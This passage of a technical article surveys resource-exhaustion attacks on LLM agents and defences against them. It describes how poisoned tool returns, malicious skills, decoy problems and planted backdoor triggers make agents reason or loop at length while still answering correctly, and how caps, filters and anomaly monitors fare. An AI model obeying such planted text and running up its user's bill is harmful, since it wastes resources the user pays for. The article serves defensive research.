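# Defending LLM agents against resource-exhaustion attacks, and testing the defences

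## How an attacker exhausts an agent's computation

A resource-exhaustion attack aims to raise the victim's computation, delay or bill. When the victim is an agent built on a large language model (LLM), the agent often still finishes its task and returns a correct answer, but uses many times the computation the task needed. An older form, the denial-of-service attack, floods a server with requests until it stops responding, and has troubled website operators since the 1990s. Once cloud providers began to charge by use, an attacker could also leave the service running and let the flood of requests run up the customer's bill, which security researchers call denial of wallet. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from work on serverless computing, a form of cloud hosting in which customers pay only for what their programs use, and applies it to LLM agents.

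### Tokens and the agent loop

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It reads the whole input, then generates its output one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each. Model providers charge per token, and an output token usually costs several times as much as an input token. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, in which they work towards an answer before giving it. The user may see a summary of this text or nothing at all, but the provider bills it like other output, so the bill for a one-word answer can include thousands of tokens.

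An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result and decides on the next step, until it has an answer. The model cannot run tools itself, so the host, the ordinary software around the model, runs them. The host also builds each model call and can block the next call. A tool return is the text that a tool, web page or other outside service sends back.

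The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the history: the instructions, the user's request, the model's output so far and the earlier tool returns. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers so that the host doesn't have to resend it, but Zhang, Xia and colleagues point out that earlier tool returns can still enter later inputs and add to the customer's bill.

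Suppose the instructions and the request take 2,000 tokens and each tool return adds 1,000. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first call, 3,000 on the second and 11,000 on the tenth. Over the ten calls it reads 65,000 tokens, although the tools supplied only 9,000. If each return were 10,000 tokens, it would read 470,000 over the same ten calls. Over a long run, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

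The security news site SC Media quotes an example from the 2026 list of LLM application risks by OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of software security risks are widely used. In this example, a turn that costs about a tenth of a cent at the start of a session costs about 50 cents by turn 100. No single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, but many such sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

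Providers reduce the effect with prompt caching. They store the processed form of text that recurs at the start of successive calls and charge less for reading it again, but the history still grows.

### Three quantities an attacker can raise

The cost of a run follows from simple bookkeeping:

cost = sum over all model calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The attacker does not set the prices. That leaves the input per call, the output per call and the number of calls.

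Padding in a tool return lengthens the input to every later model call for as long as the host keeps it. Documentation can do the same. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, lets users add third-party packages called skills, and its host inserts the documentation of every enabled skill into every model call. Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) observe in *Clawdrain* that an oversized documentation file therefore lengthens the input on every turn of every session, even if the agent never uses the skill.

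A model produces more output per call when something in the input makes it reason at length. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) altered the logic of mathematics problems so that premises were missing or did not fit the question. Four reasoning models from 2025 gave much longer responses, in the most extreme case using 26.1 times as many tokens as on the original problems from MATH, a standard benchmark of competition questions.

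An attacker can raise the number of calls by giving the agent a reason to keep searching. The security company Forcepoint describes a research agent that has been told to follow up related items. The agent consults a poisoned source that lists more related topics with every answer, so it always has another topic to investigate. Forcepoint and OWASP call this agent-tool fan-out.

In practice, these quantities affect one another. With each extra call, the model processes everything before it again, and a long output usually joins the history and becomes input. Experiments by Dong and colleagues show how far the effect can shift from one quantity to another. They built a malicious OpenClaw skill that required several rounds of needless verification before returning some news headlines. Each round called for long filler text, so the attack mainly targeted output. They ran it at three strengths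 on three commercial models and compared each run with a normal request to the same model.

| Model | Normal request | Under attack, lowest to highest | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.081 to $0.286 | 4.2 to 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.021 to $0.023 | 2.8 to 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $0.743 to $1.011 | 4.0 to 5.4 times |

Gemini and DeepSeek soon wrote small scripts to produce the filler. Gemini's output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, but its total input across all calls rose from 13,337 tokens to 218,697 at the highest strength. Each round of verification required more calls, and each call processed the growing history again. About nine tenths of those input tokens came from the cache, but Dong and colleagues priced every token at the full list rate, so their dollar figures are upper bounds. An earlier version of the paper,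 which tested only Gemini, reported a six- to sevenfold increase in tokens, and later work still cites that figure.

A ratio of this kind is called an amplification factor. It divides the resources used under attack by a reference amount, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the reference. Dong and colleagues use a normal request as the reference. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report a factor of 14,293, but they divide the input of a whole session by the input of its first call, and by that measure any harmless session with several calls also scores above one. Their most expensive attack session cost $3.40 and their most expensive benign session cost $0.025, a factor of 136.

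### Who attacks and who pays

A malicious user types the computation-heavy request directly. If the service is free or charges a flat fee, the operator pays for the extra computation. If the service charges per token, the attacker would mostly be harming themselves, unless they use someone else's account. In the denial-of-wallet attack Forcepoint describes, an attacker sends a high volume of requests with a compromised access key, and the key's owner pays for them.

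Agents can also be attacked by someone who never deals with the service and controls only something the agent will read. In the threat model of Zhang, Xia and colleagues, the attacker runs or has compromised one remote tool that the agent already uses. They need no password, no access to the victim's files or network, and no influence over the model. They act only through the text the tool returns when an honest user makes an ordinary request. Whoever owns the account the agent runs on pays the bill, whether that is a company serving its customers or an individual with a personal key.

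An attacker can get into this position easily. OpenClaw's public registry holds more than 5,700 third-party skills, which users can install with a single command, and Dong and colleagues note that users would have to audit the code manually to tell a malicious skill from a legitimate one. If the agent browses the web, an attacker may need only a web page.

Limiting each user's requests constrains a malicious user, but when a poisoned web page causes the excess computation, the same limit restricts the victim.

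### A higher bill or a lost service

Excess computation can run up the victim's bill or make the agent unavailable, depending partly on the victim's own limits. The bill keeps growing if there is no spending limit. A limit caps it, but Zhang, Xia and colleagues observe that the attack can then use up the authorised amount before the agent has finished, so the user loses the task.

When many users share the same hardware, one user's excessive use also slows the others down. Such overload can happen without an attacker. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic and reasoning that used more computation than expected saturated the available capacity and disrupted the service.

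In some systems, such as a vehicle that has to decide whether to brake, the main harm is delay rather than financial cost. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, studied robots that choose their actions with a model that reads both images and text. The attacker can only place readable text, such as a printed sign, in view of the robot's camera. On road scenes, the most effective text made the model take 6.96 times as long to respond as it did without the text, and a physically printed version made it take 4.74 times as long.

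### Why the attacker wants the task to succeed

An attacker who breaks the task usually gains little. If a tool returns an obvious error, the agent may stop or the user may cancel, and the run ends before it uses much computation. If each tool result looks useful, the agent continues. Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between local and global objectives, because the model picks its next step by what seems to advance the task, while only the host can measure and limit the total computation.

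A person or program that checks the final answer against the user's request will miss the attack, because the answer is correct. Dong and colleagues make a correct final answer part of the attacker's goal. In their comparison, eight of the nine combinations of model and attack strength produced the expected result.

In the ninth run, at the highest strength, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled its context window (the maximum text a model can take in at once), the host compressed the history, and the run continued without ever returning the right result. It cost just over a dollar, making it the most expensive of the nine. An agent that fails may therefore spend more than one that succeeds if it keeps trying to recover instead of stopping promptly. But failure does give the victim a visible sign that something went wrong.

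A successful attack leaves traces outside the answer. In one attacked Gemini run that returned the correct headlines, Dong and colleagues counted nine more model calls and six more tool calls than in the matching normal run, and the run took 56 seconds longer. Whether anyone notices depends on the interface. A chat window may display each tool call, while a terminal may show only a few reassuring progress messages. A scheduled agent may show its owner nothing while it runs, but logs and usage records still contain evidence of the extra activity.

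The survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues separates overthinking, in which the model stays on the task and stops normally after producing far too much text, from unbounded drift, in which it falls into repetition or loops and may not stop by itself. A reader would recognise drift at once but could mistake overthinking for diligence.

### From sponge examples to agents

Research on this kind of attack against neural networks goes back to *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which starts from the observation that a network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. Designers optimise for the average input, which leaves a gap between the average and the worst case. A sponge example is an input that an attacker has chosen to push the network's time or energy use towards that worst case.

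Part of the gap comes from the hardware. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros reduces the saving. In language models, the larger part comes from the number of input and output tokens. Two sentences with the same number of characters can break into very different numbers of tokens and lead to outputs of very different lengths, and each output token needs another pass through the model.

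Sponge examples frequently raised the energy use and delay of language models by a factor of 30, with a weaker effect on image models. In a test on a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, an input of 50 characters raised the response time from one millisecond to six seconds. This attack required no knowledge of the model's internals, only the ability to send queries and time the replies. The proposed defence was to set a bound based on worst-case rather than average consumption. This resembles what is now called a hard cap, a limit that software outside the model enforces and that the model cannot exceed.

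Other researchers then tried to make models produce longer outputs. A translation model stops when it generates an end-of-sentence token, and small changes to the input could delay that token until the output reached its maximum length. Later attacks applied the same idea to general-purpose language models. Many of them required access to the model's parameters, which outsiders do not have for commercial systems. Wang and colleagues add that these attacks often produced nonsensical inputs, which made them easier to detect.

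Reasoning models made attacks easier because they already tend to produce more text than a problem needs. The survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues cites long, repetitive reasoning on a task as simple as 2+3. An attacker only has to encourage this tendency, and can do so in fluent language. Kumar and colleagues' OverThink attack of 2025, for instance, puts decoy problems into the material a model consults. Attackers also need less access to the target. Wang and colleagues developed their altered problems on a small open model and found that they remained highly effective against large commercial ones.

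With agents, attackers could target the number of calls as well as the length of a single response, and the two are linked because an agent retains its history between calls. The survey describes an attack on groups of cooperating agents, called CORBA, in which a message induces each agent that receives it to pass it on, so that the agents keep one another busy. It also covers LeechHijack, in which a compromised tool slips the attacker's own computing jobs into an agent's work while the agent's output continues to look normal. The attacker therefore uses the victim's computation for their own purposes rather than just wasting it.

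### How real the threat is

Practitioners have become more worried about these attacks. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks for LLM applications widened its denial-of-service entry to "unbounded consumption", which also covers denial of wallet, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The entry rose from tenth place in the 2025 edition to sixth in the 2026 edition. SC Media links the rise to growing concern about exhausted budgets and to more complex agentic tools. The rank reflects a judgement about priorities, not a count of incidents. The entry is also broader than the attacks described above, because it includes rivals copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries.

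In Forcepoint's simulation of agent-tool fan-out, reported by the same outlet, a research agent with no call budget and no recursion limit encountered a poisoned source and made 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of 10 dollars. A second agent had both limits and a circuit breaker, a rule that ends a run when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It made one call, at a cost of 2 cents.

The set-up accounts for much of the contrast. Forcepoint chose the limit of 500 calls and the price of 2 cents per call, and it used a simulated lookup instead of a live website. Without the limit, the first agent would have continued, and Forcepoint's researcher Jyotika Singh expects the cost could then be orders of magnitude higher. An agent that stops after one call has done almost no research, so the figures measure the money saved but not the usefulness of the remaining work.

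Clawdrain is stronger evidence because Dong and colleagues used a working installation and commercial models with real billing. The sums per request are small, at most about a dollar, but they would add up with repetition. If a scheduled job triggered the skill once an hour at the highest Gemini cost, one user would pay about 190 dollars a month more than for normal requests. Dong and colleagues did not enable scheduled runs in their main experiments, and they attacked only their own installation.

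Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen a real-world example of the fan-out scenario. In July 2026 Bitsight, another security company, wrote about what it calls token torching, the use of malicious prompts to exhaust a company's tokens. IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat* reports that Bitsight had seen no confirmed case either. Its researcher Emma Stevens found 275 results on the deep and dark web in which people claimed, without proof, to have carried out such an attack or discussed how to do so. She suggests that attackers may want to drain a company's resources, cause a nuisance, or distract security staff from a more serious intrusion elsewhere.

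Google security researchers found the closest example of a real-world attack while looking for hidden instructions to AI systems on public web pages. They searched a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One page tried to lure AI readers to a second page that streams text without end. The researchers thought its author might hope to waste resources or cause timeouts, and they classified it among attempts by website owners to keep AI agents away. They named no agent that the page had affected.

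The two companies' statements and Google's scan do not rule out that such attacks happen. A victim whose agent keeps returning correct answers has little to report except a larger bill, which could have many innocent explanations. Singh adds that security teams rarely watch the billing dashboards, and the finance staff who see the bills rarely examine prompts or an agent's design.

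## Limits on reasoning length

The most direct defence against an attack that makes a model reason at length is to limit how much the model generates in each call. It does not restrict the other two quantities an attacker can increase, the input per call and the number of calls.

### Four mechanisms and what enforces them

The simplest limit is an output-token cap. The host sends a maximum token count with each model call, and the provider's software stops generation when the output reaches it. The model doesn't enforce the cap, so nothing in its input can override it.

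A developer can also state a budget in the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason for no more than 1,000 tokens. Nothing enforces this budget, and an attacker's text reaches the model through the same input. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page of developer documentation from late 2026, suggests phrases that encourage or discourage reasoning but warns that their effect can depend on the exact wording. On Claude Haiku 5.5, asking for a direct answer does not reliably reduce reasoning.

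Training can make a stated length budget more effective. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. They scored each response on whether its answer was correct and whether it kept to a length given in the prompt. The trained model could trade accuracy against length smoothly over a wide range of tasks.

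The Korean company Naver used the same method for its reasoning model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), about 300 training steps taught the model to match a stated length, which varied between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. About 100 further steps encouraged it to finish sooner when it could.

A model trained in this way is less likely to overrun, but no software stops it if an unusual input makes it do so. Someone who tampers with the training can also make a model reason for longer. The survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues lists two attacks, BadReasoner and BadThink, that plant a hidden trigger in a model and use it to cause excessive reasoning.

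The fourth mechanism changes decoding, the procedure that produces the output token by token. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called budget forcing. When the reasoning reaches a set length, the software inserts the marker that normally ends it, and the model moves on to its answer (*Continually self-improving AI*, 2026). If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, the software can append the word "Wait" so that the reasoning continues. Early-exit rules have no fixed length and instead estimate during generation whether more reasoning would help, for instance from the model's confidence in its current answer.

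Software outside the model enforces a decoding limit, as it does an output cap. Only whoever runs the model can install a decoding limit, so a company that uses a model through an API depends on what the provider offers. Budget forcing ends only the reasoning, so defenders still need an output cap against attacks that make the answer long.

### What the providers offer

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine a hard cap on output with a softer control over reasoning. Anthropic's `max_tokens` setting strictly limits a request's total output, including both reasoning and the answer. A separate effort setting guides how often and how deeply the model reasons, but does not guarantee any token count. OpenAI's developer guide, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the same arrangement.

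Google lets customers of its older Gemini 2.5 models set a thinking budget in tokens, but warns that the model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget. Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls this budget a soft limit. For Gemini 3 and later models, Google recommends named levels instead, though the model may still reason at the lowest level, `minimal`. Google Cloud lists similar levels for the Gemini 4 models. xAI also offers named levels and describes each by the kind of work it suits.

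| Provider | Setting | What it controls | Hard cap or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `max_tokens` | All output of one request | Hard cap |
| Anthropic | Effort, `low` to `max` | Frequency and depth of reasoning | Request |
| OpenAI | `max_output_tokens` | All output of one request | Hard cap |
| OpenAI | Effort, `none` to `max`, depending on the model | Amount of reasoning | Request |
| Google | Thinking level, Gemini 3 and later | Amount of reasoning | Request |
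| Google | Thinking budget, Gemini 2.5 | Number of reasoning tokens | Request |
| xAI | Effort, `none` to `high` | Amount of reasoning | Request |

Anthropic has also moved away from numeric thinking budgets, which it now describes as legacy. Customers using current Anthropic and OpenAI models can therefore enforce a numeric limit on a call's reasoning only by capping the call's total output.

The same effort level can mean different things when a model is reached through an intermediary. According to *How to Use Reasoning with the Chat Completions and Responses API*, DigitalOcean converts each level into a share of the output cap, from 20% at `low` to 95% at `max`. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, `max` leaves about 410 tokens for the answer.

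Effort settings can also fail. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a respondent confirmed that adding an output cap caused the model to reason despite this setting. It used the entire cap on reasoning and returned an empty string, so only the cap limited the cost. The same request worked through OpenAI's newer interface.

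A host might want to lower the effort partway through a run if a tool return looks suspicious. With Anthropic's models, changing the main effort setting invalidates the prompt cache. In the documentation's example, the system had to reprocess 3,546 tokens that it would otherwise have read from the cache. On some models, a beta setting can change the effort for a single message without invalidating the cache.

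### Choosing a cap

A cap is hard to set because legitimate requests vary widely in how much reasoning they need. OpenAI says its models may generate anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

Suppose an agent's benign calls use 2,000 reasoning tokens on average, and 99% of them use no more than 12,000. A cap of 12,000 tokens cuts off 1% of benign calls and still lets an attacker raise every call to six times the benign average. A lower cap reduces this excess but cuts off more benign calls, and how many more depends on the shape of the distribution. The table assumes a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities with many small values and a few very large ones, fitted to the average and the 99th percentile.

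| Cap in tokens | Honest calls cut off | Honest 20-call runs with at least one cut-off | Most an attacker can use per call, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 11.5% | 91% | 2 times |
| 6,000 | 5.3% | 66% | 3 times |
| 12,000 | 1% | 18% | 6 times |
| 24,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 12 times |

The third column matters most for agents, because one interrupted call can derail a run. Its figures are calculated as if the calls in a run were independent, which they rarely are. Long calls tend to cluster in legitimate tasks that need an unusual amount of computation. With such clustering, fewer runs would reach the cap than the table suggests, but those runs would reach it repeatedly, and they may be the ones for which the user most needs a capable model.

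To prevent incomplete answers, OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start using its models, then adjust the figure once they know what their prompts require. A developer who never adjusts it keeps a cap that, in this example, would let an attacker use more than twelve times the average number of tokens.

A cap on each call also does not limit the number of calls an agent makes. Anthropic notes that every request in a tool-use loop has its own `max_tokens`, so it does not bound the total cost. Twenty calls at the 12,000-token cap would use 240,000 reasoning tokens, compared with 40,000 for twenty average calls. Limiting that total requires a budget for the whole task.

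### When a call reaches its cap

A plain output cap stops generation when it is reached. OpenAI's interface marks the response as incomplete and gives the cap as the reason. The model can reach the cap before it has produced any visible text, and the customer then pays for the input and the reasoning but receives nothing. An agent may be left without a tool call to run, and the host has to decide whether to end the task or try again.

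Forcing the model to answer when it reaches the limit avoids an empty response and adds only the answer's tokens, but the model has to answer from unfinished reasoning. This makes a chat reply less reliable. An agent's answer may be an action, such as buying a product or deleting a file, and the host may not be able to tell that the model chose it before finishing its reasoning. Truncation at least clearly shows the host that something is missing.

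Retrying a truncated call costs the most. Anthropic suggests raising the cap if the request needed the reasoning, or lowering the effort if the model was overthinking. If it is unclear which applies, the host may simply raise the cap and retry. In the example above, a legitimate call that needs 15,000 tokens would use 12,000 on the first attempt without finishing, then 15,000 on the second, for a total of 27,000. The provider would also bill the input twice.

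An attacker can exploit automatic retries, because if the planted text is still in the input, the second attempt is likely to run long as well. If the first attempt is capped at 12,000 tokens and the retry at 24,000, the two can use 36,000 tokens in total, which is 18 times the average call and three times the original cap.

### What a shorter budget does to accuracy

Most measurements of accuracy against reasoning length come from mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. Muennighoff and colleagues tested budget forcing on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Prolonging the reasoning raised the score of their model, s1-32B, from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two problems.

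At shorter budgets, the model's accuracy also rose as it was allowed more reasoning. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of that pattern to cutting the reasoning short. A maximum length lowers the best score the model can reach, so accuracy rises as the limit is loosened. For a defender, such a curve mainly shows how much a tight limit reduces accuracy.

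Other results suggest that much reasoning is dispensable. *DyCon* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which the correct answer appears and divides its position by the total number of steps:

early-correctness ratio = earliest step with the correct answer ÷ total number of steps

For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the correct answer first appeared at a median of 32.7% of the way through the reasoning steps, so about two thirds of the steps typically came after it. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the median was 42.7%. These figures overstate what a defence could save, because the researchers used the known correct answer to find this point, and a running system does not know which of the model's provisional answers is right. The point also varies from problem to problem, and *DyCon* concludes that a single fixed stopping threshold is a poor fit.

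*Know When to Stop* (2026) analyses 960 reasoning traces from the model Nemotron-4B on the AIME 2024 problems and reports that accuracy fell sharply as responses grew longer. The length may not have caused the errors, since harder problems tend to produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. But among traces of similar length, recalculations and contradictions appeared more often in the incorrect ones. The content of the reasoning therefore provides information about correctness that a token count does not.

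### Stopping when reasoning no longer helps

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) distinguishes fixed budgets from two more flexible approaches. Routing sets the amount of reasoning in advance, for example by predicting how likely the model is to succeed with different budgets. Early exit decides when to stop during generation. Both are meant to allow more reasoning on hard problems than a limit designed for average ones would.

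Both approaches have weaknesses even without an attacker. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) notes that methods based on difficulty offer little control once they have allowed long reasoning. Some early-exit methods need an extra trained model, and others repeatedly interrupt the reasoning to test for an answer, which adds overhead. An attacker may also be able to exploit the flexibility of both approaches by planting a problem that really is difficult, which could lead a router to grant a large budget or keep the model's confidence too low to trigger an exit.

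*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system designed to recognise harmful reasoning directly. RADAR distinguishes four states: answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much and repeating the same text in a loop. It uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. One measure is the share of attention on the prompt rather than on the model's output. Another compares how attention is distributed over the same words in the prompt and the output. A small classifier combines these measures with the length of the output so far.

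Across five models, the classifier identified the states with an average F1 score of 89.8%, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Warning signs appeared before repetition began. When RADAR detects excessive or looping reasoning with high confidence, it shifts the model's attention towards the pattern of normal reasoning instead of ending the call. This reduced the rate of looping by an average of 9.8 percentage points and largely preserved performance on benign tasks.

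The reduction applies to loops, which are easier to recognise than fluent but needless reasoning. RADAR also checks only when the text length reaches a power of two, such as 8,192 or 16,384 tokens, so an attack that takes effect just after one check can nearly double the length before the next. Only the model's operator can use the method, because it reads and changes attention.

### Training a model to ignore planted problems

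A model can save reasoning if it recognises and skips problems in its input that are unrelated to its task. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how often models fail to do this and trained some to do better. They inserted unrelated tasks, from simple arithmetic to competition mathematics and programming, into ordinary requests. Their attack succeeded only if the model then failed the original task, unlike the attacks described so far, which leave the answer intact. However, the researchers also counted tokens.

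The differences between models were large. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, a planted competition problem raised DeepSeek-R1's output from 941 to 4,928 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 89.2% to below 1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used slightly fewer tokens, 845 instead of 887, but its accuracy still fell from 99.0% to 88.2%. The sharpest increases in tokens came from a programming task planted in a test of instruction following, where the output of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 rose 13.6-fold, from 2,110 to 28,718 tokens.

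Qwen-3-8B was generally more vulnerable than the smaller Qwen-3-4B, so greater size did not protect the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to build reasoning models, can make a model easier to distract.

One defence trained models on synthetic examples of the attack, first using responses that stayed on task, then pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. This improved robustness by more than 50 points on difficult planted tasks. The figure measures resistance to distraction, not tokens saved, although a model that ignores a planted task has less to write.

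In this training, it is clear what the model should refuse, because the planted tasks are designed to conflict with the real one. An attacker who wants the agent to succeed at its task would instead add work that seems to be part of that task. A model that refused all such work would also neglect instructions and details that matter.

### OTora: long reasoning with the right result

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a framework for building attacks of this kind against agents. The framework is meant for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. Its attacks lead the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The page contains demanding reasoning work and text that encourages longer reasoning in later steps. Because the history stays in the agent's input, a single visit can increase the resources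 used by several later calls.

In the threat model, the attacker can place text in content the agent reads, such as a shopping page or an email, or in instructions that other software passes to the agent. The main experiments give the attacker full access to the model, including its internal calculations, while others allow only ordinary API access. The attack must increase reasoning or delay without changing the task's outcome or breaking a safety policy. Li and colleagues count an early failure by the agent as a success for the defence, because the computation stops. By this standard, a cap that ends the agent's task would also count as a success, even though the user loses the result.

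The tests covered three kinds of agent. The first searches for and buys a product in WebShop, a simulated online store. The other two handle email and operating-system commands. The table gives each agent's delay without and with the attack, followed by how much the attack increased its reasoning tokens.

| Model | WebShop | Email | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 to 170 s, 5.1 times | 17 to 182 s, 5.3 times | 20 to 200 s, 5.7 times |
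| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 30 to 325 s, 9.7 times | 30 to 335 s, 9.9 times | 38 to 360 s, 10.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 to 310 s, 9.1 times | 28 to 320 s, 9.3 times | 34 to 345 s, 10.0 times |

LLaMA-3.1-70B's accuracy on WebShop barely changed, at 95.0% without the attack and 96.1% with it. Each setting used 50 tasks, so the 95% confidence intervals were wide (86% to 99% and 88% to 99.5%, respectively). The results are consistent with no loss of accuracy, but also with a loss of a few points.

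The delays apply only when the agent opens the attacker's page, which does not always happen. With full access to LLaMA-3.1-70B, the complete attack worked on 87% of WebShop tasks. With only API access to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was about 30% to 48%, depending on the agent. One of the methods that Li and colleagues adapted from the earlier OverThink attack produced a slightly larger increase on WebShop (10.2 times), but it was less damaging overall because its page content took effect in only 60% of cases, compared with 92% for OTora's method.

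The attacker also needs computing resources. Preparing the page content for GPT-3.5-Turbo on WebShop took 900 trial runs and almost 20 million tokens. By default, the researchers tuned the attack separately for each task. When they took the text that leads LLaMA-3.1-70B to the page, prepared it for one WebShop task and reused it on 50 others, the success rate fell from 87% to 31%.

The choice of models also limits how far the figures apply to agents in late 2026. LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-3.5-Turbo appeared before dedicated reasoning models became common, and the token counts include only reasoning visible in the agent's output. Models that generate hidden reasoning at every step use a different number of tokens in normal operation, so the factor of ten may not apply to them.

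### OTora's three proposed defences

*OTora* discusses three defences in Appendix A: budgets for reasoning and tool use, filters that remove irrelevant content, and monitors that detect abnormal runs. It argues that each must balance reducing the resources that attacks consume against harming legitimate tasks. A separate appendix reports tests of a filter and a monitor, but the paper does not test a reasoning budget.

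The filter scores each piece of fetched content for relevance from 0 to 1 and discards anything below a threshold. The monitor computes the mean and standard deviation of reasoning tokens per turn from benign runs, then ends a run if any turn exceeds the mean by a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. Li and colleagues tested the filter and the monitor on LLaMA-3.1-70B with 50 WebShop tasks.

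| Defence | Successful attacks | Reasoning tokens under attack | Benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87% | 9.7 times | 95% correct |
| Filter at 0.3 | 78% | 8.9 times | 89% correct |
| Filter at 0.5 | 68% | 7.8 times | 81% correct |
| Filter at 0.7 | 48% | 6.3 times | 64% correct |
| Filter at 0.9 | 22% | 4.1 times | 41% correct |
| No monitor | 87% | 9.7 times | 100% completed |
| Monitor at 3σ | 80% | 9.6 times | 93% completed |
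| Monitor at 2σ | 70% | 9.4 times | 84% completed |
| Monitor at 1.5σ | 58% | 9.2 times | 72% completed |
| Monitor at 1σ | 38% | 8.5 times | 55% completed |

The monitor performed little better than chance. At 3σ it ended 7% of benign runs and reduced successful attacks from 87% to 80%. Ending 7% of all runs at random would have reduced them to 81%. At 1σ the monitor did somewhat better, and 38% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 48% expected from random stops, but it also ended almost half of the benign runs. The filter was better at separating attacks from useful content, but no setting left the agent both safe and useful.

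These results bear indirectly on reasoning caps, because a monitor that reacts to one unusually long turn resembles a cap set from the distribution of benign calls, except that it ends the whole run. Attacks that escaped the monitor still used 8.5 to 9.6 times the normal number of reasoning tokens. Li and colleagues explain that OTora spreads the extra reasoning over several turns. A per-call cap would be weak whether the escaping runs had many more turns or benign turns already varied enormously. It is hard to tell which was the case, because the thresholds are given only as multiples of σ.

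Appendix A argues, without testing, that a strict budget would cut off legitimate long reasoning and a loose one would let slow attacks through, which agrees with the cap example above. It adds that attackers could respond to a strict limit by using less reasoning per step over more steps. That is plausible, but the paper reports no experiments with attacks tuned to a budget, or retuned to the filter or the monitor.

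Appendix A also calls the conflict fundamental and says that static limits alone cannot resolve it. The measurements support only the narrower claim that one simple filter and one simple monitor failed to resolve it for one model and one shopping agent. They do not show how a hard cap would perform, or how much it would add to a filter that had already removed some of the attacker's text.

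## Filtering what the agent reads

Unlike reasoning limits, a filter acts before the attacker's text reaches the model. The host runs each piece of incoming text through the filter, which passes it on, shortens it, rewrites it or rejects it.

A chatbot mostly reads the user's prompt. An agent also reads tool returns, which tend to be longer, come from outsiders and arrive many times in a run. The attack may occupy only a few lines of a page the agent needs, so rejecting the whole page can prevent the agent from completing the task.

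### Perplexity thresholds

The simplest filters look for statistically unusual text. They use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A small model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log(probability of each token))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary prose scores low and random strings score very high. The operator measures the perplexity of some benign text, sets a threshold above most of those scores, and rejects any text that scores higher.

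Perplexity filtering works well against attacks found by automatic search over tokens, because such a search often ends in a string of unrelated fragments. In *SHIELD*, Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter on two such attacks, GCG-DoS and RL-GOAL, and it reached F1 scores of 96.1% and 99.2%. On AutoDoS, whose prompts are fluent throughout, the score fell to 36.5%. Their perplexity was distributed much like that of benign prompts, so no threshold could separate the two.

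Perplexity depends on a text's wording and doesn't measure how much work the text will cause. A fluent request for an enormous calculation uses the same kind of wording as any other request.

A perplexity filter can also miss gibberish hidden in a long tool return. Suppose an attacker hides 50 tokens of gibberish, with a perplexity of 5,000, in a 5,000-token page whose other text has a perplexity of 20. The formula averages over the whole page, which then scores about 21. Scoring the page in short windows would expose the gibberish, but harmless content in tool returns, such as product codes, log files and tables of figures, can also score high.

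### Similarity to known attacks

A filter can also compare incoming text with attacks that the operator has already collected. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. For a new text with vector a and a stored attack with vector b, the filter computes the cosine similarity:

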